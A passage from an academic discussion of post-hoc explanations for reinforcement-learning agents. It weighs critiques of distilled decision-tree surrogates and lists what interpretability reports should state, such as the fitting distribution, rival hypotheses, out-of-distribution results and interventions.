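Sullivan also suggests using several imperfect models together, as chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds. A simple version would be to fit many trees to different samples. If some trees test the ball's position and others its direction, readers can see that the data don't single out one variable. But agreement among the trees would be weak evidence if they were all fitted to data from the same levels, since every tree could miss the same exception. Sullivan also warns that several explanations may confuse users.

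The dispute has continued in medicine, where critics say that explanations fitted after the fact provide only "ersatz" understanding and do not help doctors decide when to rely on a system. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) defends the value of such explanations against these and other objections.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) sides with the critics, arguing that post-hoc explanations are unstable because they approximate a complex function with a simpler one, so very similar inputs can receive very different explanations. This claim is too strong for distilled trees. A single tree explains every state in a region with the same decision path, which changes only when a state crosses a threshold. A new sample may produce a different tree, but researchers can measure this variation by fitting trees to several samples.

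Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, raise a deeper problem for scientists who train a network to predict a natural phenomenon, explain the network, and take the explanation to describe the phenomenon. They argue that this inference fails even if the network's predictions and the explanation of the network are both perfect. The network could predict every outcome correctly and still work differently from the phenomenon, so a perfect explanation of the network may not describe the phenomenon.

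The argument applies to agents by analogy, with the trained network as the natural phenomenon and the distilled tree as the scientists' model. Even a tree that matches every action therefore does not establish the network's internal structure. Oh and Jin accept that an explanation can supply a hypothesis about structure if the hypothesis has outside support or can be tested. One such test is to intervene on the phenomenon itself, which for an agent would mean changing the network's activations.

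This conclusion is compatible with Fleisher's defense. An idealized tree can explain how changes in the situation affect an agent's actions if tests confirm those effects, but without further evidence it cannot establish how the network produces those actions.

### What a research report should state

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers say what questions an explanation should answer, how much error remains, how uncertain the results are and which alternatives they tested. Sullivan adds that people who receive an explanation should know it is an idealization. Readers need five details about a surrogate of a reinforcement learning agent to judge what the evidence supports.

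- The distribution used to fit the surrogate. For the coin-seeking program, this includes the fact that the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The report should also say whether the network or the surrogate controlled the agent, and which states it used to measure agreement.
- The inputs available to the surrogate, and how the researchers chose and computed them. A tree that never receives the coin's position cannot test for it. Variables that the researchers tried and dropped belong here too, because trying many variables makes a chance success more likely.
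- The rival hypotheses, and what each predicted before the tests. "Seeks the coin", "runs right" and "chases yellow objects" are more useful than an unspecified alternative, because readers can see which of them a test could separate.
- The results in situations outside the fitting distribution, including failures. An average over many altered levels could hide a complete failure on levels where the agent has to turn back.
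- The interventions, with their controls. Moving a coin tests what affects the agent's actions, while changing activations tests how the network uses information. Researchers who made neither kind of change should limit their claims to behavior in the states they sampled.
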